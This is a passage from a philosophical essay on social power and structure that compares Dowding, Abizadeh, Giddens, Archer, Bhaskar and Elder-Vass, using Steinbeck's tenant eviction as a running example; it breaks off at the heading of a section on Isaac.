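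Their argument from history is more troublesome for him. A capitalist who takes over a favourable position today may be lucky to have it, but people's past choices made it favourable. Countries with Social Democratic histories, such as those in Scandinavia, distribute income and provide welfare differently from other capitalist countries, though all must compete internationally. The advantages capitalists enjoy without trying therefore depend partly on politics, as do many collective action problems. American workers find it hard to organise partly because the law gives them little protection against dismissal, and in the American South racist attitudes kept white strikers from joining black workers against mining companies.

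Dowding could accept much of this. If employers pressed for weak labour laws, they exercised power then, and workers now live with the results. The disagreement is about advantages that nobody set out to create. Lukes and Haglund want to drop four restrictions they find in Dowding's account: that power is intentional, requires positive action, serves the holder's wants, and works by changing other people's incentives. They think that investors can exercise power over workers they have never heard of, and that the United States showed its power by not ratifying the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. A judge has power over a defendant even though the judge's own wants should have no bearing on the sentence. But investors, states and judges are all agents. Although Lukes and Haglund greatly widen what counts as power, they still tie it to an agent who is able to affect other people's interests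 and responsible for doing so.

The two sides returned to the dispute in 2021, after Dowding's book was reissued. Lukes described it as a disagreement about why people subject to domination seem to acquiesce willingly. Dowding appeals to luck, while Lukes thinks power more likely explains it, because power relations can persist for generations through inaction and unconsidered habits. For example, people may take a male mechanic to be more authoritative than a female engineer because he is a man. Dowding regards this as the mechanic's luck, which becomes a resource if he uses it. Lukes thinks that people who perpetuate a prejudice exercise power, even unintentionally.

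Dowding replied that unconscious behaviour of this kind can deserve blame without being power over anyone, and that calling it power would understate the victims' ability to fight back. The second point seems weak, because Barry defines power by the resistance it can overcome, which allows for people under someone's power to resist. Dowding's first point is better. We can criticise the mechanic's customers for their prejudice, and the mechanic too if he exploits it, without deciding that he had power over the engineer before he knew about it.

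By then Lukes thought that he and Dowding differed less about how the world works than about how to describe it. Dowding had already argued in *Agency and structure* (2008) that structural and agential descriptions of the same events need not contradict each other. Our choice between them depends on the question we are trying to answer and on whom we want to hold responsible, and it reveals something about how we would like to change the world. He added that such judgements can still be objective. On this view, "the bank evicted the tenant" and "debt and low returns drove the tenants off the land" can both be true, though someone who wants to sue the bank will prefer the first description and someone who wants to reform farm credit the second.

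That position is milder than "redundant or misleading" suggests. Someone who holds it concedes part of the charge of depoliticising, by accepting that a choice of description carries political commitments, but does not have to accept that structures hold power.

### Abizadeh's three tests

Abizadeh rejects a premise that Barry's and Dowding's definitions share, that agents have power only through what they do. He agrees that power, in the sense at issue, belongs to intentional agents. But he thinks that many people whom Dowding would call lucky have power, and he defends this with three tests:

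- The *welcome test*, which the mugged almsgiver failed, requires that the agent favour the outcome. For a power not yet used, the outcome must be one that would come about if the agent favoured it.
- The *intentional action test* requires that the outcome come about by way of something the agent does intentionally.
- The *linkage test* requires that the agent's favouring the outcome help to explain the intention behind the action.

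Ordinary, active power, which Abizadeh calls *agential* power, requires all three. In the eviction, the bank wanted the field cleared, sent a driver to clear it, and sent him for that reason.

The linkage test doesn't require the agent to intend the outcome. Abizadeh imagines a film mogul who uses his power over women's careers to coerce them into sex. This has two results he doesn't intend. Women on his sets defer to his artistic judgement, and years later he goes to prison. He likes the deference, and his general taste for subordinating women explains both why he likes it and why he intends to coerce them. So he exercises power in bringing the deference about. He also causes his imprisonment, but he doesn't favour it, so causing it is not an exercise of his power.

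An agent can also pass the test by favouring a whole package of results without caring about each one. Suppose a devout tyrant cares only about carrying out his religious adviser's instructions and is indifferent to his subjects, whose lives depend entirely on what he does. Abizadeh counts him as exercising immense power over their welfare, because he favours his own actions being effective and therefore favours the whole package of results. The package can include results that the agent regrets, if other considerations outweigh the regret. Steinbeck's spokesmen say that every man in the bank hates what the bank does, but on this account their hatred would not show that they lack power if they still preferred, all things considered, to carry on.

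This second route may be too generous, because the mogul's prison sentence also followed from actions that he wanted to be effective. To reach different verdicts in the two cases, Abizadeh has to say that the tyrant favours whatever follows from his obedience, while the mogul never favoured a package that included prison. That is plausible for these two, but with real people it may be hard to say which unforeseen results belong to the package.

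### The assassins

Abizadeh then uses a series of hypothetical killings to separate power from decisiveness and from causation. In the simplest, only one assassin can reach the victim's hiding place, and she shoots him. Her action is both necessary and sufficient for his death. In another, a victim lies tied up in the boot of a car, and three small assassins push it over a cliff, though any two could have done it. The victim would have died even if one of them had stayed at home, so under a test like Dahl's, which requires an outcome that would not otherwise have happened, none of the three exercised power.

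Abizadeh applies the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which legal theorists use to assign causal roles. Any two of the three assassins were enough to push the car. Each man is necessary to two of the three possible pairs, so each is a partial cause of the death and has some power together with the others. In the same way, the replaceable tractor driver wasn't decisive but still helped cause the house to fall.

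In the next example, the agent does not even cause the outcome. Assassin A will shoot a sleeping man at 3 a.m. whatever happens, to make sure that he is dead by sunrise. Assassin B kills him at 2.30, so A unknowingly shoots a corpse and does not cause his death. Abizadeh nevertheless holds that she exercised power and achieved her aim, because she had made certain that the man would be dead by sunrise. He says the same of a farmer who will switch on a rainmaking machine only if the day stays dry. It rains naturally, so she leaves the machine off. Leaving it off was an intentional action, because she was acting on a plan to use it if necessary.

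These verdicts depend on how we describe the outcome. Assassin A ensured that the man would be dead by sunrise, but not by 2.45, and Abizadeh accepts that she could not ensure that she would be his killer. Barry and Dowding could also say that the farmer has the power to make it rain but was lucky today and didn't need to use it. Since the farmer has the capacity on either description, the choice makes little difference to who has power. Cases where people couldn't have acted at all are harder for Dowding.

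### Power without acting

A mafia godfather's henchmen discover that a police officer is building a case against him. They know his aims so well that they murder the officer before the godfather has heard of the threat. He passes the welcome test because he would have wanted the officer dead, but he fails the intentional action test because he gave no order. His henchmen would have acted differently if his aims had been different. Abizadeh calls this *elicitory* power, because the godfather's preferences lead other people to bring about the outcome without his acting.

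It is natural to suspect that the godfather's ability to take revenge lies behind all this. Abizadeh considers three versions of the suspicion:

1. The godfather may have earned a fearsome reputation by what he did in the past. Abizadeh replies that he exercised agential power then and benefits from elicitory power now. Some reputations also come with a position. A government that knows how large corporations behave may keep taxes low for fear that one will leave, whatever its owner has done before.
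2. The godfather may have a standing intention to punish failure. Abizadeh concedes that this would make him like the farmer with the machine, and so an active holder of power. But another godfather might be disposed to take revenge without ever having formed a plan.
3. His power may consist in what he *would* do if his men failed him. Abizadeh answers that he would have the same power if they only believed he could take revenge.

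He then removes the threat. An old godfather has outlived his rivals and cannot leave his bed. His men would not take revenge on one another for him, but they are so used to serving him that they can't imagine doing anything else. What happens still depends on what he wants. In another example, people in a racially unequal society attend closely to how light-skinned people want them to behave. A darker-skinned person buys skin-lightening cream to get the same treatment. The buyer exercises agential power to imitate a power that light-skinned people have without doing anything.

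The last step combines elicitory power with the absence of causation. Abizadeh's four kinds of power can be set out as follows.

| | The agent's action or preference helps cause the outcome | It does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **By intentional action (agential)** | The assassin who alone can reach the victim | The farmer who would have made it rain |
| **Without intentional action (elicitory)** | The old godfather | The immobile small capitalist |

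The immobile small capitalist owns a business and wants low taxes, but family duties prevent him from leaving. Hundreds of similar owners could leave, so the government keeps taxes low to avoid losing those owners. His own preferences don't affect that decision. Abizadeh still attributes power to him, because policy would change along with what he wants. If small firms came to need educated workers, their owners would all prefer higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise them. Abizadeh contrasts this with merely benefitting, however regularly, from clean water supplied by a system that needs no maintenance. If you wanted kombucha instead, the taps would still supply water.

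The immobile owner's case is less convincing than the old godfather's. If he alone changed his mind, taxes would not change. They follow his preferences only when a change in the economy alters everybody's preferences at once. Dowding's definition instead holds the owner's wishes fixed and varies what others want. If the mobile owners stopped caring about taxes, the immobile one could do nothing to keep them low. He is like Ann would be if she had no vote on the committee and Ben and Cal happened to agree with her. "Luck" seems a better word for this than "power", and Abizadeh calls it perhaps the most controversial kind of power he defends.

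Abizadeh's test is still useful for Dowding's example. If British governments would have changed their farm policy had farmers wanted something else, the farmers had elicitory power even if they never lobbied. If ministers would have promoted home-grown food regardless, Abizadeh and Dowding agree that the farmers merely benefitted.

### Where structures come in

The phrase "structural power" causes a good deal of confusion here, because writers use it for several different things. Abizadeh separates them:

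- *Structure power* is the power of a structure itself. A structure might have causal power, for example, by providing background conditions that let one event cause another.
- *Structuring power* is an agent's power over structures, to create or reshape them.
- *Positional power* is the power an agent has because of a position in a structure. Almost all social power is positional in this broad sense. Even lifting a boulder depends on other people not being disposed to stop you, which may depend on who owns the boulder.
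- *Structural power*, in Abizadeh's own strict sense, is power that an agent has because of a social position and that works without intentional action.

In the eviction, the law of debt gives the bank positional power over the tenant. A legislature that can rewrite the law has structuring power. Mill had positional power over his wife but lacked the structuring power to abolish it. Any power the law itself may have is structure power, a concept Abizadeh grants is important but sets aside.

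His reply to Dowding is therefore a disagreement within the agent-centred view. He accepts that agents can have power while asleep, bedridden or unaware of what others do for them, and that structures can explain why they have it. But the welcome test applies to every kind of power he defends, and only something with preferences can pass it, so the godfather example doesn't support the claim that the market has power over the bank.

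### Responsibility and shared power

Abizadeh rejects one motive for tying power to action, the thought that we can blame people only for what they choose. He notes that we resent friends who forget important occasions and people who take pleasure in others' pain, though they did not choose to forget or to feel that pleasure. He suggests that we can blame people for attitudes that respond to their own judgement about reasons, as preferences generally do. On this view, a powerful person who never acts can still be responsible for an outcome.

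The kind of power people have affects what we may demand of them. People who can change an outcome only together with others may have an excuse for not preventing it. Someone whose preferences cause harm without any choice on their part may deserve social disapproval, but not state coercion. Abizadeh suspects that we should not resent the immobile capitalist at all, though we might still ask him to help prevent the harm. This concession makes the label "power" less important in the capitalist's case, since resentment is one of the main things that usually follows from it.

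The theory is also useful to anyone who wants to influence the powerful. If a government responds to what investors want, a campaigner can change policy by changing the investors' preferences, even if the investors never act on them.

Abizadeh also prefers the term "structural power" to "privilege" because people can share structural power equally. If a society has an effective norm that passengers give up their seats to anyone in physical hardship, everyone there has the power to get a seat when they need one, without having to ask. The same goes for a norm of helping people in danger, or a law that guarantees basic health care.

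People can therefore lose structural power without anyone taking it, though Abizadeh doesn't discuss this. If passengers gradually stopped giving up their seats, everyone would lose the power to get a seat when they needed one, even if nobody intended the change or gained from it. An agent-centred theory can describe that loss, because the people who lost the power are agents, but it doesn't allow that the fading norm had power over them.

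## Giddens's view that agents and structures make each other

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens thought that all social structure lasts because people renew it by using it. For example, a man who gives up his seat to someone on crutches follows a norm, and without meaning to he also shows everyone else in the carriage that it still holds. If passengers stopped giving up their seats, the norm would disappear. If Giddens is right, it is too simple to ask whether agents or structures have power, since neither comes first and then acts on the other.

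Giddens first set out his theory of *structuration* in *Central Problems in Social Theory* (1979). In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), he offered it as a way out of a dispute between two groups of sociologists. Functionalists and structuralists gave priority to the social whole and stressed how it constrains people, while interpretive sociologists gave priority to people's own experience and said little about constraint. Giddens accused both of "imperialism" for giving one side priority. He wanted sociologists to study social practices instead, meaning regular activities such as paying, teaching and voting, which involve both people and institutions.

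### Structure as rules and resources

Giddens used *structure* to mean the rules and resources that people draw on when they produce regular relations with one another. He called the visible pattern of those relations a *system*. In a school, the relations between teachers and pupils belong to the system, and the structure is whatever teachers and pupils know and use to keep those relations going. Sociologists often picture structure instead as something outside people that holds them in place, like the girders of a building.

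Giddens modelled his idea of a rule mainly on a formula for continuing a series of numbers, an example he took from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, rather than on a written regulation. You understand the formula if you can write down the next number, even if you can't state the formula. People likewise know how to take turns in a conversation, though few could explain how they do it. Giddens called this kind of knowledge *practical consciousness*. Rules both help to fix what things mean and attach penalties to conduct. A rule that workers must clock in at eight tells them what to do and is also part of what makes a workplace an industrial bureaucracy.

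Resources are either *allocative*, giving people control over things, or *authoritative*, giving them control over other people. In the eviction, the bank's land, money and tractor are allocative resources, while its right to direct the driver's working day is an authoritative one. Thompson (1988), in *La teoría de la estructuración*, the Spanish version of a 1984 essay, notes that this distinction let Giddens criticise Marxists who traced domination to property and paid little attention to authority.

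The central idea is the *duality of structure*. Healy (1998), in *Conceptualising Constraint*, quotes Giddens's 1979 definition of structure as "both the medium and outcome of the reproduction of practices". For example, a woman who says in English that it looks like rain uses the rules of English to do so. She intends only to comment on the weather, but she and millions of other speakers keep English in existence by speaking it.

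Giddens concluded that structure exists only in the practices in which people use it and as "memory traces" that guide what they do. For example, English grammar would no longer exist if every speaker forgot the language at once.

### Consequences that nobody intended

People keep English alive by speaking it, usually without intending to, and Giddens thought that much of social life persists in a similar way. He distinguished a single act that sets off a chain of events from many separate acts that combine. In one example of a chain, someone switches on a light and so alerts a prowler, who runs into a policeman and spends a year in gaol. Turning on the light counts as something the person did, and alerting the prowler probably does too, but the prison sentence doesn't, because too many other things had to happen first.

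Giddens illustrated combined acts with a model of ethnic segregation. Five-pence and ten-pence pieces are scattered at random over a chessboard, and each coin is then moved until at least half of its neighbours are of its own kind. The coins end up extremely segregated, although the rule represents only a reluctance to be in the minority. Giddens called the segregation that results when families choose houses in this way "everyone's doing and no one's".

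Unintended consequences can also become the conditions of later action. Thompson cites Giddens's example of the cycle of poverty, in which deprived children do badly at school, get poor jobs and then raise deprived children. Giddens insisted that the usefulness of such a cycle to society does not explain it. The American sociologist Robert Merton had suggested that a ceremony may persist because it brings a scattered group together and strengthens its identity. Giddens replied that the group's need for the ceremony does not explain why anyone attends. Elster similarly objected to explaining unemployment by its usefulness to capitalists.

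### How a day's wage reproduces an employer

The tractor driver's three dollars a day show how the parts of the theory fit together:

1. The bank's manager offers the driver three dollars for a day's ploughing. He can do so because the bank has money, land and a tractor, and because both men take it for granted that whoever pays for the day may say what happens in it.
2. The driver accepts because he expects a grocer to take the money. He needs no theory of money for this, only the practical knowledge of how to use it. The grocer takes it because she expects her suppliers to do the same.
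3. Each of these exchanges gives the people involved another reason to expect the next one to work. The driver wanted bread and the grocer wanted a sale, but between them they have also helped to keep money in use.
4. By evening the field is ploughed. It belongs to the bank, which can sell the crop and pay more wages out of the proceeds. The driver has food, which his family eats.
5. The next morning the driver again has no land and little money, and the bank again has both. The result of yesterday's bargain has become the situation in which he must decide whether to accept today's.

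The driver has also spent a day following instructions, so he has helped confirm the employer's right to give them. Neither he nor the manager had to intend any of this.

Giddens placed exchanges of this kind in a longer chain, which Thompson sets out as private property, money, capital, the labour contract and profit. People can convert each item into the next. A landowner can mortgage a field for money, buy a tractor with it, hire a driver to work the land at a profit, and buy another field. Someone with no property can enter the chain only through the labour contract. The bank and the driver both reproduce the arrangement, but it leaves them in very different positions.

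But actions need not reproduce the structures that shape them. Healy reports the sociologist Ian Craib's objection that the unintended consequences in Giddens's examples usually help to maintain the system, though Giddens gave no general reason why they should. The tenants' history supports Craib. A farmer who borrows to plant keeps tenant farming going for another season, but also adds to the debt that may end it. Giddens can accept that actions sometimes fail to reproduce a structure, but then he needs a separate explanation for each structure that lasts.

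### Power in every action

Giddens defined an agent as someone who could have acted differently. Suppose that A, as a practical joke, balances a cup of coffee so that it will probably spill when picked up, and B picks it up and spills it. On Giddens's account, B spilled the coffee and A did not, even though only A intended it to spill. B counts as the agent because B could have done something else, and the coffee would then have stayed in the cup.

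Giddens used "power" to mean the ability to make a difference to what happens, which comes with being able to act differently. He had already argued in *Power, the dialectic of control* (1982) that power and action are logically linked. Anyone who acts has some power, and a person who loses all capacity to make a difference stops being an agent. This is a very broad version of "power to". Unlike Barry, Dowding and Abizadeh, Giddens did not require that the agent want the outcome.

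This definition is too broad to show who has power *over* the tenant, because everybody in the scene has power just by doing something. For this, Giddens used a narrower term, "control". In a later chapter of his book, *Structuration Theory, Empirical Research and Social Critique* (1984), he defined it as the capability of some actors or groups to influence the circumstances in which others act. The bank has a great deal of control over the tenant in this sense.

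Giddens held that control is never complete, because every form of dependence gives subordinates some resources to influence their superiors. He called this the *dialectic of control*. A driver, for example, can plough badly, neglect the engine or leave in the middle of the season. Giddens added that how much subordinates can do with their resources varies greatly between settings.

The eviction suggests one reason for the difference. A landowner who needs tenants to bring in a crop must keep them on the land and reasonably willing to work. Once the bank has a tractor, it no longer needs the families. The tenant may still delay the bank for an afternoon with his rifle, so Giddens would be right to say that he has some influence left. But he has lost the influence that came from being needed, which he could use every year without risking being hanged. Subordinates can therefore always keep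 some influence, as Giddens claims, and still lose nearly all of what they had.

### Who has the power, and where it comes from

Giddens observed that writers on power tend either to define it as an agent's capacity to get what he or she intends or to treat it as a property of society. He wanted to keep something of both views. In his account, agents exercise power by using resources that belong to social systems, and people reproduce those resources as they use them. He also denied that power is itself a resource, so he avoids the "vehicle fallacy" that Morriss found in Dowding.

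The bank holds power over the driver, and the source of that power is a reproduced system of money, property and wage labour. The bank's dollars and land would give it no power over him if grocers stopped accepting the dollars and courts stopped enforcing land titles. Abizadeh would call the bank's power positional. Giddens adds that the bank's position lasts because other people maintain it every day, including the driver, whom it puts at a disadvantage.

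Giddens said that structure constrains as well as enables, but his definitions give it no power of its own, because only those who could have acted differently have power, and a rule or a banknote could not have. His segregation model illustrates this. Suppose a family wants to live in a mixed neighbourhood and none is left. Every household that moved exercised power in Giddens's sense, and together they took this option away from the family, but no household controlled the pattern. The family has lost "power to", yet nobody holds "power over" it as a result. Giddens thus explains in more detail than Dowding how such losses come about, but he does not name a different holder of power.

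### Archer's charge of conflation

The British sociologist Margaret Archer objected that Giddens had merged agents and structures so thoroughly that nobody could study either apart from the other. If structure exists only when people draw on it, and people act only by drawing on it, we cannot compare how much each contributed to an event. In a 1982 paper, she asked theorists to specify when there would be "more voluntarism" and when "more determinism". Healy reports the same charge in terms of constraint. On his reading, Giddens cannot describe how constraint varies in degree within or between systems, because structures, systems and agents all "collapse into one another".

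Healy's example of the problem is a worker on a car assembly line. Giddens would have to say that she and the company make each other. The company shapes her day, but she has no influence over the company, and it would carry on as before if she left. The sociologist Nicos Mouzelis, whose work Healy is discussing, wanted to amend the theory to account for this. He argued that people in high positions can change the rules that people lower down have to follow. Healy thinks this is an improvement, but he finds it circular. Mouzelis identifies a high position by the power to change rules and explains that power by the position, so to explain where the hierarchy came from, we have to assume a structure that already exists.

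Thompson's criticism of "rules and resources" leads to a similar conclusion. The car maker Ford and the publisher Macmillan have different rules for hiring, firing and making decisions, but both are capitalist firms. Thompson argues that they share a set of conditions that limits the kinds of rule either firm can have, rather than a further rule that employees follow as they might follow one about lateness. People at Ford could rewrite many of its rules without making it any less capitalist. Judging whether a reform has changed the social structure or only one institution therefore requires distinguishing these conditions from an institution's own rules.

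In a passage reproduced in *The Individual as Product and Producer*, Giddens says that the constraints on individuals vary through history, and that there is no sense in which structure "determines" action or the reverse. He also allowed researchers to set one side aside temporarily. They could study an institution without examining the skills of the people who keep it going, or study people's strategies without asking how the institution arose. Giddens considered this separation purely methodological. Thompson suspects that it covers up a conceptual problem, because a principle that relates the state to the economy does not become a rule people follow just because we study it separately.

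Archer's question may not need a general answer. *Free will, determinism and the "problem" of structure and agency* argues that how far social conditions affect people's choices must be settled empirically, case by case. That seems right about the eviction. To find out how much choice the driver had, we would ask how many other jobs there were, what relief his family could claim, and how quickly the bank could replace him. But these questions separate the driver from his circumstances, so Archer is right that research requires the distinction. One can accept this point without accepting her theory, which rests on the critical realist claim that societies are real in their own right.

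### The worker with one feasible option

Thompson raised a different objection, about what Giddens meant by an agent. Giddens accepted that structures constrain people by limiting their options, and gave the labour contract as an example. People with no property and no other means of living have to sell their labour to someone who owns the means of production. They may be able to choose their employer, but not to do without one. Elsewhere Giddens had written that an agent with no options is no longer an agent. Thompson pointed out that a person with only one option has no options to choose between. If so, structure can abolish agency, and the two are opposed rather than two sides of a duality.

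Giddens answered by distinguishing having only one option from having only one *feasible* option. Someone with only one option could not have acted differently and is not an agent. The propertyless worker has other options, including starvation, but since he wants to live, taking the job is the only reasonable one. He therefore takes it for a reason. Giddens complained that some sociologists treat "having no choice" in this sense as if it were the same as blinking when something moves close to your eye.

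Giddens counted even a prisoner who is bound, gagged and in solitary confinement as an agent, because he might go on hunger strike or kill himself. Thompson objected that almost nothing could stop a person from being an agent by that standard, so we can no longer learn anything useful about constraint from the concept. He proposed that researchers study how people's options vary with class, age and sex, along with the wants and needs that make an option worth having. They could then say that some people are freer than others.

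Part of this dispute comes from an ambiguity in "could have acted differently". *Free will, determinism and the "problem" of structure and agency* separates two readings. On the categorical reading, the driver might have refused the work even if everything about him and his situation had been exactly the same. On the counterfactual reading, he would have refused if his beliefs or desires had been different, for instance if he had cared more about the tenant's house than about his wages. The second reading is much easier to reconcile with social causes, because the driver can have acted for his own reasons even if poverty explains why those reasons prevailed. The paper adds that some philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, deny that a free agent must have been able to act differently.

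Giddens's reply works as a point about explanation. The driver takes the job because he wants to feed his children, and he might refuse it if he could feed them another way, so the labour market does not move him as gravity moves a stone. But Thompson has the stronger argument about power. The manager and the driver can both refuse, so the ability to refuse does not distinguish them. They differ in the consequences they face, since the manager would have to find another driver, while the driver's children would go hungry.

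### Is structure more than what people know and do?

An individualist can object to Giddens from the other side, because the duality of structure looks like methodological individualism with a more elaborate vocabulary. If structure exists only in practices and memory traces, then it exists only in what individuals do and know. Giddens came close to saying this himself when he wrote that we can understand how unintended consequences keep a practice going without any explanatory variables beyond those that explain why individuals take part in the practice and what follows from it. Watkins could have agreed to that, and Coleman's diagram represents much the same explanation.

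Giddens denied that his view was even close to methodological individualism. His main reason was that people are not fully formed before they enter the structures they reproduce, as calling a society the product of its members suggests they are. The driver learned what a wage was, and what a man owes his family, from people who already lived with wages and families. What he knows also presupposes institutions such as banks and employers, which is the difficulty Lukes raised for Watkins.

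These reasons count against the older versions of individualism but have little force against structural individualism. Giddens and structural individualists like Coleman seem to disagree only slightly about what exists.

Equipment poses the same problem for Giddens as it did for the ontological individualist. The tractor is the bank's *resource* only because people recognise the bank as its owner, but what the tractor can do does not depend on anyone's memory.

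Whether a structure constrains anyone is a separate question from what it is made of. *Free will, determinism and the "problem" of structure and agency* points out that a mob consists only of people, but nobody expects it to behave just as each of them would alone.

Structure may be internal to all individuals taken together, but most of it is external to each one. Giddens blurred this distinction when he said that structure is not external to individuals and is in a sense more internal to them. The rules that make three dollars worth having are partly in the driver's memory, but mostly in the memories and habits of grocers, clerks, judges and other men looking for work. Even if the driver forgot all of these rules, he would still need the bank's money.

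## The critical realist view that structures have causal powers of their own

Critical realists draw a stronger conclusion than Giddens did from cases like the driver's. The British philosopher Roy Bhaskar developed critical realism, a philosophy of science, in the 1970s. Its followers hold that sciences discover real things with the power to produce effects, even when nobody can observe them directly, and that societies are among these things. On this view, the law of debt and the wage system have causal powers that no lender or labourer has alone.

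### Why Bhaskar thought that societies are real

Bhaskar made the argument in *The Possibility of Naturalism* (1979). Ehrbar's *Annotations to Bhaskar's Possibility of Naturalism* reproduces the book's central chapter with a commentary. Bhaskar started from what people need in order to act at all. Someone who speaks uses a language that already existed, and someone who pays a bill uses a currency that other people already accept. Bhaskar compared a person in society to a sculptress, who makes a statue from stone she did not make. He concluded that people inherit society rather than create it, and that by using it they either reproduce it or change it.

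Bhaskar meant this as a correction to the sociologist Peter Berger, who had described a loop in which society produces the individuals who produce society. Bhaskar objected that this made people and society two phases of one process, when they are different kinds of thing. Only people have purposes. Couples reproduce the nuclear family by marrying, but that is not why they marry. Likewise, the reason a town's rubbish is collected need not be the collector's reason for collecting it.

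Something can exist before an individual does and still be only a manner of speaking, so Bhaskar needed a test of what is real, which he took from natural science. Nobody can see a magnetic field, but physicists believe in it because of its effect on iron filings. By the same test, society is real if certain physical movements would not occur without it. Bhaskar found examples in the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who remarked that nothing obliged him to speak French with his countrymen, but that he could not possibly do otherwise. Similarly, a manufacturer is free to use the methods of an earlier century, but doing so would ruin him.

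Bhaskar conceded to the individualists that everything in society happens through somebody's action, and that a social structure lasts only while people keep up the activities it governs. A wage system would not exist if nobody worked, whereas a magnet has its field even when there are no filings nearby. He also accepted that social structures depend on people's ideas of what they are doing and may last for only one period of history.

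Bhaskar thought that relations were real, as well as people and the things they make. He took sociology to be mainly about lasting relations, such as those between capitalist and worker or student and teacher, whereas individualists tend to take "society" to mean "the group" and to think of riots. Some of these relations are *internal*. A relation between A and B is internal if A would not be what it essentially is unless B stood in that relation to it. The relation between landlord and tenant is internal on both sides, because neither can exist without the other. The relation between a traffic warden and the state is internal on only one side, because a traffic warden could not exist without a state, but a state can exist without traffic wardens. Two cyclists who pass each other on a hilltop are not internally related.

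Bhaskar added that, for a sociologist, the relations hold between positions that individuals step into. Ehrbar comments that a factory's machines work on their materials whatever the society, but social relations determine who may enter by which door, who runs the machines and what happens to the product. In the eviction, relations between positions likewise determine that the driver works the tractor for three dollars and that the crop goes to the bank.

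The magnet test establishes less than Bhaskar wanted. It shows that a world without French would sound different, which no structural individualist denies, but it leaves open whether French is anything more than its speakers and the relations between them. Ehrbar thinks the empirical evidence on methodological individualism is contradictory, since nothing happens in society unless some individual carries it out. Experiments will not settle the matter because, as Bhaskar pointed out, nobody can seal off a society in a laboratory to isolate one cause.

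### Archer's cycle

Archer, who had accused Giddens of merging structure and agency, separated them by date. Understanding Society's *The social world as morphogenesis* (2012) describes her position as a form of dualism, which treats agents and structures separately and in their own terms. She called her approach *morphogenetic*, a word she borrowed from the systems theorist Walter Buckley for processes that change a system's form. It divides any stretch of history into a cycle of three stages:

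1. **Conditioning.** People find themselves in a situation that earlier actions left behind. It makes some courses of action cheap and others expensive, and gives some people a stake in keeping things as they are.
2. **Interaction.** People pursue their aims in that situation. They bargain, organise, compete and get in each other's way. The situation influences what they do but does not determine it.
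3. **Elaboration or reproduction.** The structure comes out changed, which Archer called morphogenesis, or much as it was, which she called morphostasis. The result is often something that nobody wanted, and the next cycle starts from it.

Her best-known illustration is the literacy campaign in Cuba after Fidel Castro's revolution. In a simplified version, everyone who can read teaches one other person each year, so the number of readers doubles annually. If a share *p* of the population can read at the start, everyone can read after log₂(1/*p*) years. A country where one person in four can read needs two years, and one where one in sixteen can read needs four. Neither the new government nor its volunteers chose the starting share. Earlier governments and landowners did much to produce it, and though some of those responsible are dead, the lower starting share still adds two years to the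 second country's campaign.

The volunteers' effort matters too. If only half of the readers take a pupil each year, the number of readers grows by half instead of doubling, and the two countries need about four and seven years. We can therefore vary the inheritance and the effort separately to see how much each contributes. At least in cases as tidy as this one, Archer can describe differences in the degree of constraint, which Healy complained that Giddens could not do.

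A population's inherited age structure is harder to change. Suppose a country's birth rate halved forty years ago, so that it now has too few workers to support its pensioners comfortably. Even if everyone wanted more workers and agreed on how to get them, it would take about twenty years for the first additional children to start work. Immigration could help sooner, but only if another country had workers to spare. In the meantime, the shortage would persist without anyone enforcing it, believing in it or even knowing about it.

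This is persuasive as a research method, but it does not show that structures have powers of their own, because a literacy rate is only a count. Each literate Cuban can read just as well without the others, so the relations among them produce nothing new. The same is largely true of an age structure. Le Boutillier (2008), in *Dualism and duality*, argues that Archer's theory requires proof that social structures exist as emergent things in their own right, and that the demands of her realism and Bhaskar's have not been met. Giddens never claimed so much, so his theory does not need this proof.

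### Elder-Vass on emergent power

In *The Causal Powers of Social Structures* (2010), the sociologist Dave Elder-Vass carefully tries to explain how structures can have causal powers of their own. A whole has an *emergent power* if the relations between its parts enable it to do something that the parts could not do without those relations. Water, for example, can put out a fire, although it consists of hydrogen, which burns, and oxygen, which feeds a fire.

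According to Understanding Society's *Structures and structuration* (2011), Elder-Vass holds that for every causal power of a structure it must be possible to give a mechanism involving individuals and their relations. This requirement addresses individualists' distrust of emergence, which can sound like a refusal to explain. Someone who attributes a power to a social whole has to name the parts, the relations and the mechanism, and to say what the same people could do if they were not related in that way. The table does this for an organisation (Steinbeck's bank) and for passengers who uphold the norm of giving up seats to people in physical hardship.

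| | The bank | The passengers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts | Managers, clerks, drivers | People committed to the norm |
| Relations | Jobs that carry duties, wages and the authority to give orders | Each expects the others to support anyone who upholds the norm |
| Mechanism | A manager's order leads to a ploughed field because the driver accepts that obeying it is part of his job | A seated man expects disapproving looks and gets up, and in time he does so out of habit |
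| Emergent power | To lend, foreclose and farm across a county | To get seats for those who need them, even from people who would rather sit |
| The same people, unrelated | One could knock down a house, but none could foreclose on it | Each could ask for a seat and be ignored |

The passengers are an example of what Elder-Vass calls a *norm circle*, a group of people committed to endorsing and enforcing a particular norm. Carrigan (2011) explains in *Dave Elder-Vass on Normativity* that many sociologists have attributed this role to "society", a vague and seemingly ubiquitous entity. Elder-Vass instead attributes it to particular circles, which have "emergent causal powers to influence their members". The same person may belong to one circle that defends queues and another that defends Sunday rest, and the two may have different members.

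The relations also explain why the bank can still foreclose after replacing every manager and clerk, which is another case of multiple realisation.

In his Understanding Society post, Little doubts that any of this calls for the word "emergent". Sugar is sweet although carbon, hydrogen and oxygen are not, but he points out that we can derive its sweetness from the chemistry of the components, the bonds between them and the workings of the tongue. He concludes that sweetness is not a new causal power. Elder-Vass can reply that the bonds are exactly what he means by relations. Without them, only carbon, hydrogen and oxygen remain, none of which is sweet, so an explanation that includes the bonds describes the whole rather than eliminating it.

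That reply seems right, but it makes the view much more modest. Structural individualists already include relations and positions in their explanations. If an emergent power is one that we can explain by individuals *and their relations*, they can accept that the bank has emergent powers and disagree only about what to call them.

Elder-Vass also disagrees with Bhaskar, perhaps more than their shared vocabulary suggests. Bhaskar insisted that the social is not the group, but Elder-Vass (2010), in *Normative institutions*, argues that we understand social structure best as the causal powers of social groups. This makes his claims easier to check, since we can ask who is in the group, but it brings him close to the agent-centred theorists. The bank meets List's conditions for agency anyway. A norm circle is not much of an agent, but it has much in common with Lovett's latent team, the diners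 ready to help get rid of the homeless man.

The labour market in the eviction fits less well. The men looking for work are related, because each must take three dollars a day if the next man would. Without that competition, the driver could hold out for more. The low wage is therefore an effect of the relations between the men. But no group upholds it, and the job-seekers, who are the parts, would all prefer a higher wage. It would be very odd to call it a power that the job-seekers have as a group.

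### Isaac on the teacher and the student

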